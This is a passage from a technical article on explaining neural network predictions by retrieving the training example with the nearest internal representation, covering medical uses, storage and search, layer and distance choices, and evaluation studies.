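# Explaining a neural network's prediction by retrieving its nearest training example

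## What the method does and where it comes from

Explanation by nearest training example is a way to explain a single prediction of a neural network, a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numerical weights. The weights mean little to a human reader, so a person usually cannot tell why the network gave a particular answer. The method searches the network's training data for the example whose internal representation is most like that of the new case, then displays it with its known label so that the person can compare the two.

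Suppose a hospital runs a CT scan of a patient's head through a classifier, a network that assigns each input to a category, and the classifier reports bleeding inside the skull. Next to the answer, the doctor sees the training scan that the network represents most similarly, along with the label experts gave it, subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain). The doctor can then judge whether the two scans are alike. Lee, Yune, Mansouri and colleagues describe such a system, built from the scans of fewer than 1,000 patients, in *Explainable, Radiologist Mimicking, Deep-Learning for Detection of Acute Intracranial Haemorrhage*. Their classifier already produced attention maps, which mark the regions of a scan that most influenced the answer. They judged that the maps did not fully explain the decisions, so they had the system also retrieve training images with relevant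 features. The pictures in AuntMinnie's *New algorithm overcomes imaging AI challenges* show each test scan beside its attention map and the similar scans the system retrieved.

Radiologists do much the same without a computer. Baselli, Codari and Sardanelli (2020) point out in *Opening the black box of machine learning in radiology* that when radiologists are unsure of a scan, they look through atlases and textbooks for a similar case, and accept the published diagnosis only if the match is close and the diagnosis is secure.

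### Layers, feature vectors and logits

A network learns from training examples, each paired with a label. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The weights then stay fixed. Whatever the network retains of the examples is spread across the weights, and it does not access the examples themselves when processing a new input. Retrieval is therefore a separate step, added after training, that does not change the prediction.

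A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. For each input, the last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, produces a list of numbers called the input's feature vector. The output layer applies a linear function to the feature vector to produce one score per class. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities.

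*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes, for example, an image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A photograph enters as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels, and passes through eight layers with weights. The last hidden layer represents the photograph as 4,096 numbers, from which the output layer computes 1,000 logits.

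With only two classes, a single logit is enough. *Hybrid deep learning and feature optimization approach for early detection* gives the usual formula for a classifier that detects multiple sclerosis in brain scans. The classifier multiplies each number in the feature vector by a learned weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias to get the logit. The probability of disease is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)).

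The distance between feature vectors measures something quite different from the distance between raw inputs. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of two photographs subtracts the colour values at each position and combines the differences. If the same elephant appears on the left of one photograph and the right of the other, the values differ at many positions. Photographs of two unrelated objects against the same blue sky may come out close together. Raw text has the same problem. "There is bleeding" and "there is no bleeding" differ by one word, but a doctor would act on them in opposite ways. A network that has learned to tell classes apart has had to discard some incidental details of position and wording and keep what helps it separate the labels.

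Krizhevsky and colleagues took five test photographs and found the six training photographs with the nearest feature vectors to each. The retrieved dogs and elephants appeared in various poses, and the retrieved images were "generally not close" to the test images in raw pixels. They contrasted this with retrieval using codes that a network learns from pixels without labels, which tends to find images with similar patterns of edges whether or not the subjects match. Five photographs are too few to measure how well the method works, but they show that feature vectors can retrieve images of the same subject even when the pixels differ.

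A more basic objection to searching among the raw inputs is that the nearest scan in pixels would be the same for every network trained on those data, however well it had learned, so it could hardly explain what one particular network did. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) make a similar point in their survey, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, where they write that distance in the input space describes the data and seems to carry no information about how the model works internally.

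### The definition

Write x for the query, the input whose prediction is to be explained, and T for the set of training examples. Let h(x) be the feature vector that the last hidden layer produces for x, and let d be a distance between feature vectors. The explanation of x is then

e(x) = arg min over t in T of d(h(x), h(t)),

that is, the training example t that makes the distance d(h(x), h(t)) as small as possible. This example is the query's nearest neighbour. The commonest choice for d is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract the two vectors number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

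For example, a haemorrhage classifier might have a last hidden layer of only three numbers, with output weights (1, −1, 0.5) and bias −1. A new scan has the feature vector (2, 0, 1), so its logit is 2 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and its probability of haemorrhage is about 0.82. The training set holds scan A, with feature vector (2, 1, 1) and the label "haemorrhage", and scan B, with feature vector (0, 2, 1) and the label "no haemorrhage". The Euclidean distance from the new scan is 1 for A and about 2.8 for B, so the method displays A. The output layer gives A a haemorrhage probability of 0.62 and B one of 0.08. Because the output layer receives only the feature vector, two scans with identical feature vectors must get identical logits, however different they look. This is the main reason for measuring the distance at the last hidden layer.

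The person sees the original scan t and the label a human annotator gave it, but never the vectors. That label may differ from the network's prediction for t, and from its prediction for x. Poché and colleagues warn that an example on the wrong side of the network's decision boundary will confuse the reader it was meant to reassure. Many systems show the k closest examples, called the k-nearest neighbours, instead of just one.

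The same search can also produce the prediction itself. In *Recommender-based bone tumour classification with radiographs*, Hinterwimmer, Smits Serena and colleagues (2024) trained a network on X-rays of ten kinds of bone tumour, stored its features for the training images, and diagnosed each new patient by a vote among the nearest stored cases. The network's own output was right for 54.1% of the test images, while a vote among three neighbours was right for 92.9%. The second figure is surprisingly high, since only 62.6% of the retrieved images shared the query's diagnosis. Under a strict majority rule, almost every successful query would have needed exactly two matching neighbours out of three. Whatever the true margin, the neighbours show a doctor how the vote was decided, but they don't explain why the network's output layer gave its own answer.

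### Three questions about the retrieved example

The search directly identifies only which past case the new scan most resembles in the network's representation. A person looking at the retrieved scan may also want to know whether that case caused the prediction, or whether the network should be used on this kind of scan at all.

A small distance between two inputs does not show in what respect they are alike. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may credit the colour while the model relies on the shape. *Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training for glioma classification* (2021) describes an attempt to address this problem for a network that classifies brain tumours. The system retrieves similar atlas scans by comparing activations in every hidden layer, then draws lines between the parts of the input and retrieved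 scans that account for their similarity. Although the network's accuracy was reasonably good, the lines suggested that it had not learned the information its developers considered most relevant, which the retrieved scans alone would not have made clear.

Whether the retrieved example caused the prediction depends on its influence, meaning how much the prediction would change if the network were retrained without it. An example can easily resemble the input and still have little influence. If the training set holds fifty nearly identical scans and one of them is the nearest neighbour, the network would probably have learned much the same without it. Poché and colleagues therefore treat similar examples and influential ones as separate kinds of explanation. Baselli and colleagues draw this distinction less carefully. They hold that heat maps show the radiologist "where" and neighbouring cases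 supply the "why". Part of their argument is that a different training set would have produced a different model. That is true of the training set as a whole, but it doesn't show that any one scan made the difference.

Baselli and colleagues proposed a useful scheme for judging whether the stored cases are suitable for classifying a new scan. They treat the scan as a point among those cases and distinguish three situations. If it falls in a crowded region where the cases share one diagnosis, the neighbours support the classification. If the region is crowded but the diagnoses are mixed, the scan probably lies near the boundary between classes, and the doctor should treat the new patient's diagnosis as uncertain. If the region is empty, the network had too few similar cases to learn from. A nearest-neighbour search returns a case even when the region is empty, so the distance has to be shown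 with the retrieved image, and someone has to determine by measurement when a neighbour is too distant to be relevant. Baselli and colleagues did not test the scheme in an experiment, and they left open which distance measure to use.

### Origins

The idea comes from medicine and from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by retrieving and adapting the solution of an old one. Such a system can justify its answer by pointing to the old case, which a neural network cannot do unaided. In 1999, Caruana, Kangarloo, Dionisio and colleagues proposed a way for networks to do this in *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods*. According to Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, the 1999 paper used a network that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. To explain a prediction, Caruana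 and colleagues took the patient's hidden-layer activations, computed their Euclidean distance to the activations for every training case, and presented the closest case. The trained network thus determined how similar two patients were, so nobody had to decide by hand how to weigh a difference in age against a difference in blood pressure. The 1999 paper gave no detailed results and no trials with users.

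Shin and Park, in South Korea, developed a related idea in the same year. They found the nearest past cases by distance in the input space, weighting each input feature by its importance to the network. For one of their importance measures, they set a feature to zero, recorded how much the prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training set. Keane and Kenny regard the Korean work as the more complete of the two, and suggest that researchers neglected the hidden-layer version because it seemed less transparent. That objection is somewhat reasonable for tables of patient data, where a reader can understand a heavy weight on age but not the seventeenth number in a feature vector. It is much weaker for images, because a single pixel means very little on its own.

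By 2009, researchers had found shortcomings in simply showing the nearest neighbour. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2009), Cunningham and Nugent argued for choosing cases by how useful they are as explanations. Nugent and colleagues had already considered cases that lie nearer the decision boundary than the query does. For instance, if the prediction is that a drinker is over the legal limit, a similar person who drank less and was still over it may be a more convincing example than the closest match.

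The familiar description of the method for deep networks, which have many hidden layers, comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton distinguishes transparency, an understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information from a trained model without revealing its mechanism. Explanation by example is post-hoc. Lipton credits it to Caruana and colleagues and explains that, after training a network, one can use the activations of its hidden layers to find an input's k-nearest neighbours. The sample explanation is that a tumour is classified as malignant because, to the model, it looks much like certain other tumours. Researchers had used the same procedure to examine word2vec, a model that turns words into vectors, by listing each word's nearest neighbours.

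Lipton also warned that a post-hoc explanation can be plausible but misleading, particularly when its designers tune it to please its audience. He asked anyone who offers one to set a clear objective and give evidence of meeting it. Such evidence was still scarce when Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results for systems that pair a neural network with case retrieval to explain the network. They found 21 distinct systems, but fewer than five papers that adequately tested whether the cases helped users.

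The technique has become an ordinary part of medical software. In 2026, *Explainable ensemble deep learning with semantic searching for skin disease classification* described a web-based classifier that also retrieves the five most similar images from a database. It compares images using features from the same trained model, measuring their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two feature vectors. A review from the same year, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, lists similarity to clinical reasoning as one strength of explaining by example and dependence on the quality of the feature space as a limitation.

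## Storing the training examples and running the search

To find a query's nearest neighbour, a system needs the feature vector of every training example. Computing these vectors takes much longer than comparing them, so developers pass the whole training set through the network once, after training, and store the vectors.

1. Fix the trained weights. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier for 60 passes through its data, then froze the weights before extracting any vectors.
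2. Switch off everything random. Many networks train with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, and with augmentation, which rotates, crops or otherwise alters each example. If either stays on, the same scan gets a different vector every time.
3. Pass each training example through the network. Store its feature vector, its label, the network's own prediction for it, and an identifier that leads back to the original image or text.
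4. When a query arrives, prepare it exactly as in step 3 and compute its feature vector.
5. Search the stored vectors for the k closest to the query's.
6. Use the identifiers to fetch the original examples, and display them beside the query.

Lee, Clarke and colleagues did nearly all of this at NASA for a drone that follows forest trails, in *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*. Their network classifies a photograph by whether the drone is pointing left of the trail, along it, or right of it. They stored the 200 numbers that the last hidden layer produces for each of 15,488 training photographs. For each test photograph, they retrieved the three nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and printed a label and a distance above each. They also tried replacing the output layer with a vote among the three neighbours, which gave an accuracy of 89.8%, compared with 89.1%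 for the original network.

### Storage and search time

At the usual precision, each number in a vector takes four bytes, so storing the vectors takes the number of examples times the vector length times four bytes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports searches of two collections of very different sizes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs, and the network produced 512 numbers for each, so the vectors take 50,000 × 512 × 4 bytes, or about 102 MB. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs with 2,048 numbers each, so its vectors take about 10.5 GB, which still fits in the memory of an ordinary server.

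These figures are manageable because they cover a single layer. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and Balazinska) reports that the activations of every layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, fill 1.35 TB for just 10,000 images. The last hidden layer would need about 82 MB. Without stored activations, each query took more than 120 seconds when a late layer had to be recomputed for all 10,000 images. Developers therefore have to choose a layer before they build the store, and changing it later means passing the whole training set through the network again.

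An exact search, or brute-force search, computes the distance from the query to every stored vector and keeps the k smallest. On the ImageNet vectors that means about 2.6 billion subtractions per query, which computers can do quickly. Sun and colleagues used the exact search in Faiss, an open library for searching vectors. The network and the search together took 10.31 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.04 for a method that needed no search, a difference too small for someone waiting for an explanation to notice.

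The same software can rank by cosine similarity if every vector is first divided by its length. The squared Euclidean distance between two of these scaled vectors, u and v, equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so the closest vector also has the highest cosine similarity.

Larger collections, or services that answer a great many queries, may need an approximate search, which examines only part of the store. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss library*, describe one common design. An algorithm first sorts the N stored vectors into K clusters of nearby vectors and records the centre of each. At query time, the search compares the query with the K centres and then with the vectors in the P closest clusters. If the clusters are equal in size, this takes

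K + P × N/K

distance computations, a number that is smallest when K = √(PN). With 1.28 million vectors and P = 10, that means about 3,600 clusters and 7,200 distances instead of 1.28 million. Real clusters are uneven, so the formula is only a rough guide.

An approximate search can miss the true nearest neighbour if it lies just inside a cluster that the search skipped. Developers measure this by recall, which here means the share of queries for which the approximate search returns the same nearest neighbour as an exact one. At a recall of 90%, one reader in ten sees an example that is probably captioned as the nearest but is not. The substitute may well be almost as close, but there is little reason to accept the error when an exact search is practical.

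Compressing the vectors saves memory but, like the fast search, can introduce errors. Storing each number in one byte instead of four would cut the ImageNet vectors to about 2.6 GB, but it slightly distorts the distances. To reduce both kinds of error, Douze and colleagues describe using the fast search to pick a shortlist, then recomputing the distances on the shortlist from the full vectors. This puts the shortlisted examples in the right order, but it cannot recover an example that the shortlist left out.

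Sun and colleagues also tried searching a random 1% of the ImageNet training set. This eliminated the extra search time and hardly changed their results, because they needed only the distance, which they used to judge whether an input was unfamiliar. Sampling does not work for explanation, because the sample would omit the nearest training example 99 times in 100.

### What to show beside the example

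The reader needs both the retrieved example's label and the network's prediction for it. If the two differ, either the network gets this training example wrong or the label is wrong. Wrong labels are not rare. A hiker wearing three cameras took the NASA photographs, and each photograph's label recorded only which camera had taken it. One photograph labelled "centre" shows trees blocking the way ahead. A reader who saw only that label might take it as support for flying straight on.

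The display should also include the distance, but a figure such as 0.31 can't be interpreted on its own because the scale varies from network to network. To give it context, developers can take a few thousand examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training, find each one's distance to its nearest stored neighbour, and sort the distances. The display can then show that the new scan is further from its nearest neighbour than, say, 97% of those examples are from theirs. Training examples are unsuitable for this comparison because each would match itself at distance zero and, even if the search skips that match, the network's weights have already been adjusted to fit them.

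Showing several neighbours is more informative than showing one, mainly because their labels can differ. In the NASA test, all three neighbours had the same label for 4,548 of the 5,184 photographs. The vote was wrong for about 6% of these and about 42% of the rest. However, 261 of the 531 errors came from unanimous votes, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the vote could not reliably show whether a prediction was correct.

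Retrieving more neighbours also helps the reader see which resemblances are accidental. Dong and colleagues retrieved ten neighbours for a photograph of a blue car. Six of the ten cars were blue, and all ten had visible wheels. They inferred that colour mattered to the classification, but less than structure. They could not have inferred this from one neighbour, and even with ten the conclusion is tentative, because nearly every photograph of a car shows wheels, whether or not the network relies on them.

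### ExMatchina and similar software

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, needed an implementation of explanation by example for a study of which explanations people prefer. They found none openly available, so they wrote and released *ExMatchina*, a library for models built with the TensorFlow software. The user supplies a trained model, an array of training examples and the name of a layer. For a query x, the library returns the training example t with the highest cosine similarity

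cos(a(x), a(t)) = Σ aᵢ(x)aᵢ(t) / (√Σ aᵢ(x)² × √Σ aᵢ(t)²),

where a(x) is the list of activations that the chosen layer produces for x, and each sum runs over the whole list. It can also return several of the best matches.

The developers recommend using the layer immediately after the last convolution. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image and produces a grid of activations for each filter, and a "flatten" layer then joins the grids into one list. This list is the feature vector of the last hidden layer only if the output layer comes directly after it. In the NASA network, the flatten layer produces 512 numbers, another layer turns them into 200, and the output layer computes its three scores from those. Following the recommendation would mean comparing the 512 numbers, whereas the NASA researchers compared the 200. A user who wants the last hidden layer should therefore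 look up its name in the model's summary and enter it explicitly.

*ExMatchina* returns the examples and their positions in the training array. The user has to look up the labels, run the network on the retrieved examples, and work out how unusual the distance is. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, does the same retrieval and returns similarity scores with the positions. Captum lists the function under "influence", although the scores measure only similarity. It also warns the user when a vector is all zeros, because cosine similarity would then require dividing by zero. Xplique, another open library, lets the user set the layer, the distance and the number of examples.

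### Stale vectors and mismatched inputs

A retrieval system can fail unnoticed because a search always returns something. The most common cause is probably a stale index, which holds vectors computed by an earlier version of the network. Retraining from a new random start arranges the features differently, so the seventeenth number in an old vector may be unrelated to the seventeenth number in a new one. The software still compares the two vectors without raising an error because they have the same length.

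Captum saves the training activations to disk under a model name that the user chooses, and by default it reloads them on later runs when it can. A developer who retrains the network but keeps the old name may therefore compare queries from the new network with training vectors from the old one. Developers can avoid this by giving each set of weights its own name or by turning off the setting that reloads saved activations.

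Differences in preprocessing cause similar problems. If different programs prepare the training images and the queries, a small discrepancy in cropping or in the order of the colour channels shifts every query vector. Developers can catch both faults by submitting a few training examples as queries, from the original files. Each should retrieve itself, or an exact copy, at a distance of almost zero. This test misses errors that affect stored examples and queries alike, such as omitting a rescaling step used during training. To look for those errors, developers can check the stored predictions against the labels. If the accuracy is well below what the network achieved on its training set, the stored vectors are suspect too.

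### Duplicates

Near-identical examples can also inflate test accuracy when they appear in both the training and test sets, and retrieval tends to expose this. Lee and colleagues at first divided the NASA photographs at random between training and testing, and the network scored almost perfectly. When they looked at the nearest neighbours, every test photograph had a near-duplicate in the training set. The photographs were video frames, taken ten per second, and the random split had put adjacent frames in different sets. They then divided the video into blocks of 64 frames and discarded the first and last 16 frames of each test block. The 89.1% accuracy comes from this stricter split. Some of the resemblance probably remains, because 16 frames is only 1.6 seconds of walking.

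Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used the same kind of search to look for test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that had duplicates in the training set. They retrieved the nearest training image for each of the 10,000 test images in each dataset, and an annotator went through the pairs from the closest outwards, stopping after 20 consecutive pairs that were plainly different. They found 286 test images with duplicates in the CIFAR-10 training set and 891 in CIFAR-100. Most duplicates were the same photograph with a shift, a change of scale or altered colours. The annotator was needed because a distance cut-off alone would have caught most duplicates but also flagged many pairs that were not duplicates.

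Duplicates make the evidence in an explanation seem stronger than it is. Five neighbours from one patient's scan series look like five independent cases. It is better to store a patient or source number with each example and show only the closest one from each source, noting how many others from that source were retrieved.

### Private training data

This method shows the user somebody else's data, whereas most explanation methods show something about the query. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that the retrieved examples may expose personal information. Removing names is not always enough, since a photograph of a face or an account of a rare illness can identify a person without one. The researchers suggest differential privacy, a family of techniques that add random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single individual, but leave its effect on the explanations to later work. It seems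 an awkward fit for a method that has to show one individual's record in enough detail for the user to compare it with the query.

A more practical course is to restrict who may see the examples, or to search only those the organisation has permission to show. Faiss can skip vectors that fail a test the user supplies, and if few examples remain, an exact search over them takes little compute. The caption should then describe the result as the nearest example that may be shown. If the true nearest neighbour is a much closer scan that the reader may not see, the system can still report its distance and label, provided these don't reveal who the patient is.

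People may also withdraw consent after the store is built. The operator then has to delete both the original example and its vector, which some indexes make difficult. HNSW, for example, is a popular approximate index that links vectors in a graph. According to Douze and colleagues, the Faiss version does not support deletion, so the operator would have to rebuild the index. Deleting an example from the store also doesn't change the network's weights, which may retain some of that person's data.

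## Choosing the layer and the distance measure

A developer must choose which layer's activations to store and how to measure the distance between them, and either choice can change the example the reader sees. The last hidden layer is the usual starting point, because identical feature vectors there give identical logits. In practice, two inputs almost never have identical feature vectors, so it matters how much the logits can differ when the vectors are only close.

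### What a small distance guarantees

Write w_c for the list of output weights that belongs to class c, W for all these lists together, and b for the biases. The logits of an input x are then Wh(x) + b, and the logit of class c is

z_c(x) = w_c · h(x) + b_c.

The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Subtracting the same expression for a training example t removes the bias:

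z_c(x) − z_c(t) = w_c · (h(x) − h(t)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger in size than the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together. Writing ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v, this gives

|z_c(x) − z_c(t)| ≤ ‖w_c‖ × ‖h(x) − h(t)‖.

The logit of class c therefore changes by at most the length of w_c times the Euclidean distance between the two feature vectors.

The same reasoning shows when the neighbour must get the same prediction as the query. Suppose the network predicts class c for x. Its lead over another class k is z_c(x) − z_k(x), and moving from x to t can reduce that lead by at most ‖w_c − w_k‖ times the distance. The network must therefore also predict c for t if, for every other class k, the distance is smaller than

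(z_c(x) − z_k(x)) / ‖w_c − w_k‖.

The smallest of these values is the distance from the query's feature vector to the nearest decision boundary. Showing it next to the distance to the neighbour could be useful. The guarantee covers only the network's prediction for t, not t's label.

The change reaches these limits only when the difference between the two vectors is parallel to the weights. In a layer of 2,048 numbers, a difference in a random direction typically has about 2% of its length along any one w_c, so most logits change by far less than the limit.

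Two inputs can have equal logits and very different feature vectors. If a network computes ten logits from 512 features, the feature vector can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Networks with more classes than features may have no such directions. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) discusses an image classifier with 768 features and 1,000 classes, whose logits can preserve everything in the feature vector. Even in that classifier, small movements in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave the highest class probability almost unchanged, because it is a single number.

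### A worked example

For example, a network might tell cats from dogs using three features, with output weights of (2, 0, 0) for cat and (0, 2, 0) for dog and no biases. The query has the feature vector (3, 1, 0), so its logits are 6 for cat and 2 for dog, and the network predicts cat with probability 0.98. The store holds four examples. The last column gives the Euclidean distance between the logits instead of the feature vectors.

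| Example | Feature vector | Logits (cat, dog) | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cat | (2.8, 1.2, 0.1) | 5.6, 2.4 | 0.30 | 0.996 | 0.57 |
| B, cat | (3, 1, 4) | 6, 2 | 4.00 | 0.62 | 0 |
| C, cat | (6, 2, 0) | 12, 4 | 3.16 | 1 | 6.32 |
| D, dog | (1, 3, 0) | 2, 6 | 2.83 | 0.60 | 5.66 |

The nearest example is A by Euclidean distance, C by cosine similarity and B by logit distance. The dog, D, is nearer than two of the three cats by Euclidean distance, so if A were missing from the store, the reader would see a dog next to a prediction of "cat".

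The query's lead for cat is 4, and the difference between the two lists of weights, (2, −2, 0), has length 2.83. Any example within 4/2.83 = 1.41 of the query, including A, must be classified as a cat. D lies outside that range. The lead falls from 4 at the query to −4 at D, and this change of 8 is the largest possible at that distance.

C points in the same direction as the query but is twice as long, which doubles both logits and raises the probability of cat to 0.9997. A change of length can alter which class comes first only if the classes have biases. If the dog class had a bias of 5, the query's logits would be 6 for cat and 7 for dog, while C's would be 12 and 9. The network would then classify the query as a dog and C as a cat, even though their cosine similarity would still be 1. Cosine similarity therefore offers no guarantee like the one for Euclidean distance.

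The case for B is that the third feature has no effect on either logit, so a difference in it cannot explain the prediction. However, the network computed 4 for this feature on one image and 0 on the other, which suggests that the images differ in a way a person might notice. There is also evidence that details with little weight in the prediction can be useful. Shin and Kim measured distances after removing the 512 main directions of variation from the feature vectors, then combined these distances with the highest class probability. In 382 of 385 test conditions, the combination separated correct predictions from errors at least as well as the probability alone. Logit distance would probably lose much of this information.

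Euclidean distance also has a weakness, because it depends on the scale of each feature, which is partly arbitrary. In the example, dividing the third number by 100 in every vector would leave every prediction unchanged, but B would move to within 0.04 of the query and replace A as the nearest example. In most modern networks, even when a feature matters to the prediction, multiplying it by ten and dividing its output weights by ten would leave every logit unchanged but alter both the Euclidean distances and the cosine similarities. Training usually keeps the scales reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the feature with the widest range matters most to the prediction.

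### How the neighbours change with depth

A simple way to compare layers is to measure label agreement, the share of queries whose nearest neighbour has the label that the network predicts. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, measured it at several depths, using cosine similarity and 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, agreement rose from 0.962 at the first layer to 0.998 at the last. On CIFAR-10, whose images are harder to classify, it rose from 0.328 at the first layer to 0.756 after three convolutional blocks and 0.881 at the last.

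The last figure in each series appears to come from the output layer. The last hidden layer scored 0.997 on MNIST and 0.877 on CIFAR-10, which differ from those last figures by one and four images in 1,000, respectively. Yadav and Chaudhuri concluded that the last layer was the best one to search, and used it when they later removed neighbours from the training set and retrained. The MNIST results add little support for that conclusion, since even the first layer scored above 0.96. The CIFAR-10 results are much stronger evidence against using early layers.

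Besides producing high agreement, a useful layer has to preserve some of the differences between images in the same class, such as two cats. A system that discarded everything except the predicted class could show any training image that the network puts in that class. Agreement would be close to perfect if the network fitted its training data well, but the reader would learn nothing beyond the prediction.

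Dong and colleagues show how this detail changes with depth. They searched each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for the neighbours of their blue car. The first three layers mostly retrieved images with the same blue and white colouring but little similarity in shape. Layers 7, 9 and 14 retrieved cars with similar bonnets, headlights and tyres. In layers 18 to 20, the neighbours still had wheels and the general shape of a vehicle, but some looked quite unlike the query.

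They also let the neighbours vote on the class, and found that the choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the number of neighbours did. On CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19 but much worse at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the vote was most accurate at the middle layers, where it beat the network.

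The drop at layer 15 may come from the design of ResNet, which groups its layers into blocks and adds each block's input to its output. Layer 15 is the last convolution in its block, so its activations are only the correction that the network then adds to the representation. Layers 16 and 19 each begin a block and so work from the full representation. If this is the reason, developers should take activations after the addition at the end of a block.

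These results are weaker evidence against the last hidden layer than they first appear. The 20 layers don't include the last hidden layer, which in ResNet-18 comes after the final block and averages its grid of activations. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for explanation, where it matters more that the neighbours match the network's prediction than the true class. If the neighbours at a middle layer vote for the right class when the network has chosen a wrong one, they can't show why the network made the mistake.

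### Testing the distance measures

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared distance measures on images, text and tables of numbers, using three tests they regard as minimal requirements.

The model randomisation test checks whether a measure depends on what the network has learned. It ranks all the training examples by their similarity to a query, first with the trained network and then with a copy whose weights are random. The correlation between the two rankings should be near zero. A measure that compares raw inputs gives a correlation of exactly 1, because it doesn't use the weights.

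The same-subclass test measures a finer resemblance than the label agreement measured by the same-class test. For CIFAR-10, the researchers randomly sorted the ten kinds of object into two new classes, so cats and lorries might share a class, and trained a network to separate the two. For each query that the network classified correctly, the test checks whether the nearest neighbour is the same kind of object, for example whether a cat retrieves another cat.

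| Measure | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer, Euclidean | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Last hidden layer, dot product | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

At the last hidden layer, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity perform almost equally well. The dot product does much worse because it equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of both vectors, so a long training vector can score highest even when its cosine similarity to the query is low. In the cat and dog example, lengthening the dog's vector D to (10, 30, 0) would raise its dot product with the query to 60, compared with 20 for C and 9.6 for A. The dog would then be the best match for the cat and for many other queries.

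Hanawa and colleagues found this pattern in several measures based on dot products of gradients, including influence functions, which estimate a training example's influence without retraining. A few training examples whose vectors had extreme lengths were retrieved repeatedly for queries of any class. The fault doesn't appear in every network. At the last hidden layer, the dot product scored 1.00 in the same-class test with one CIFAR-10 network and 0.20 with another, so a developer who tested only one model could easily miss the fault.

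Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, which compares the gradients of two examples. A gradient lists, for each weight, how quickly the network's error on one example changes as that weight changes. The method computes each training example's gradient using its label, and the query's gradient using the predicted class as the label. It then retrieves the training example whose gradient has the highest cosine similarity to the query's.

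Its near-perfect same-class score is less impressive than it looks, because the labels enter the calculation. Considering only the output weights, and leaving out the biases, the similarity of two examples is

cos(r, r′) × cos(h, h′),

where h and h′ are their feature vectors, and r and r′ are their lists of class probabilities after subtracting 1 from the entry for the label. With two classes, the first factor is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. This would change D's similarity to the query from 0.6 to −0.6, so a dog could not win as long as the store held a cat with positive similarity. The formula thus largely builds in agreement between the labels.

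The same-subclass score is better evidence because the calculation doesn't use the subclass labels. However, the averages in the table exaggerate gradient cosine's advantage, because its averages include six simpler models with no hidden layer as well as the seven neural networks used for the hidden-layer averages. On the seven networks alone, gradient cosine averages about 0.72 in the same-subclass test, compared with 0.64 for cosine similarity at the last hidden layer.

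Comparing the raw inputs by cosine similarity also averages 0.64 on those seven networks. The last hidden layer is therefore no better than the raw input at finding the same kind of object when training gave the network no reason to separate the kinds. One possible reason is within-class collapse, in which the feature vectors of a class tend to shrink towards a single point late in training. In one of the researchers' examples, a news classifier assigned a headline about an election poll to world news. At the last hidden layer, both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity retrieved a headline about an approaching hurricane, labelled science and technology. Gradient cosine retrieved a headline about another poll from the same election, but so did comparing the raw text.

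The extra detail takes far more storage, because a gradient has one number for every weight in the network. The largest network in the comparison, MobileNetV2, has 2.2 million weights. Its gradients for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take up about 440 GB uncompressed, compared with about 256 MB for the feature vectors. The researchers used only 5,000 of the images.

Passing the tests does not prove that a measure is faithful to the network's reasoning. A program could pass the first two by seeding a random number generator with the network's weights and showing a random training example that has the predicted label, which would explain nothing. The third test is harder for an unfaithful measure to pass, but it checks only whether the explanation looks sensible. The randomisation test also had a fairly lenient pass mark. Both last-layer measures passed overall, although on one table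 of image statistics their rankings from the trained and random networks had a correlation of about 0.6.

### Weighting features by their contribution

Twin systems use the output weights to decide which features should count in the search. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, pair a network with a nearest-neighbour search over the same training data. The search compares contributions instead of activations. At the last hidden layer, the contribution of feature i is

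c_i(x) = w_ĉ,i × h_i(x),

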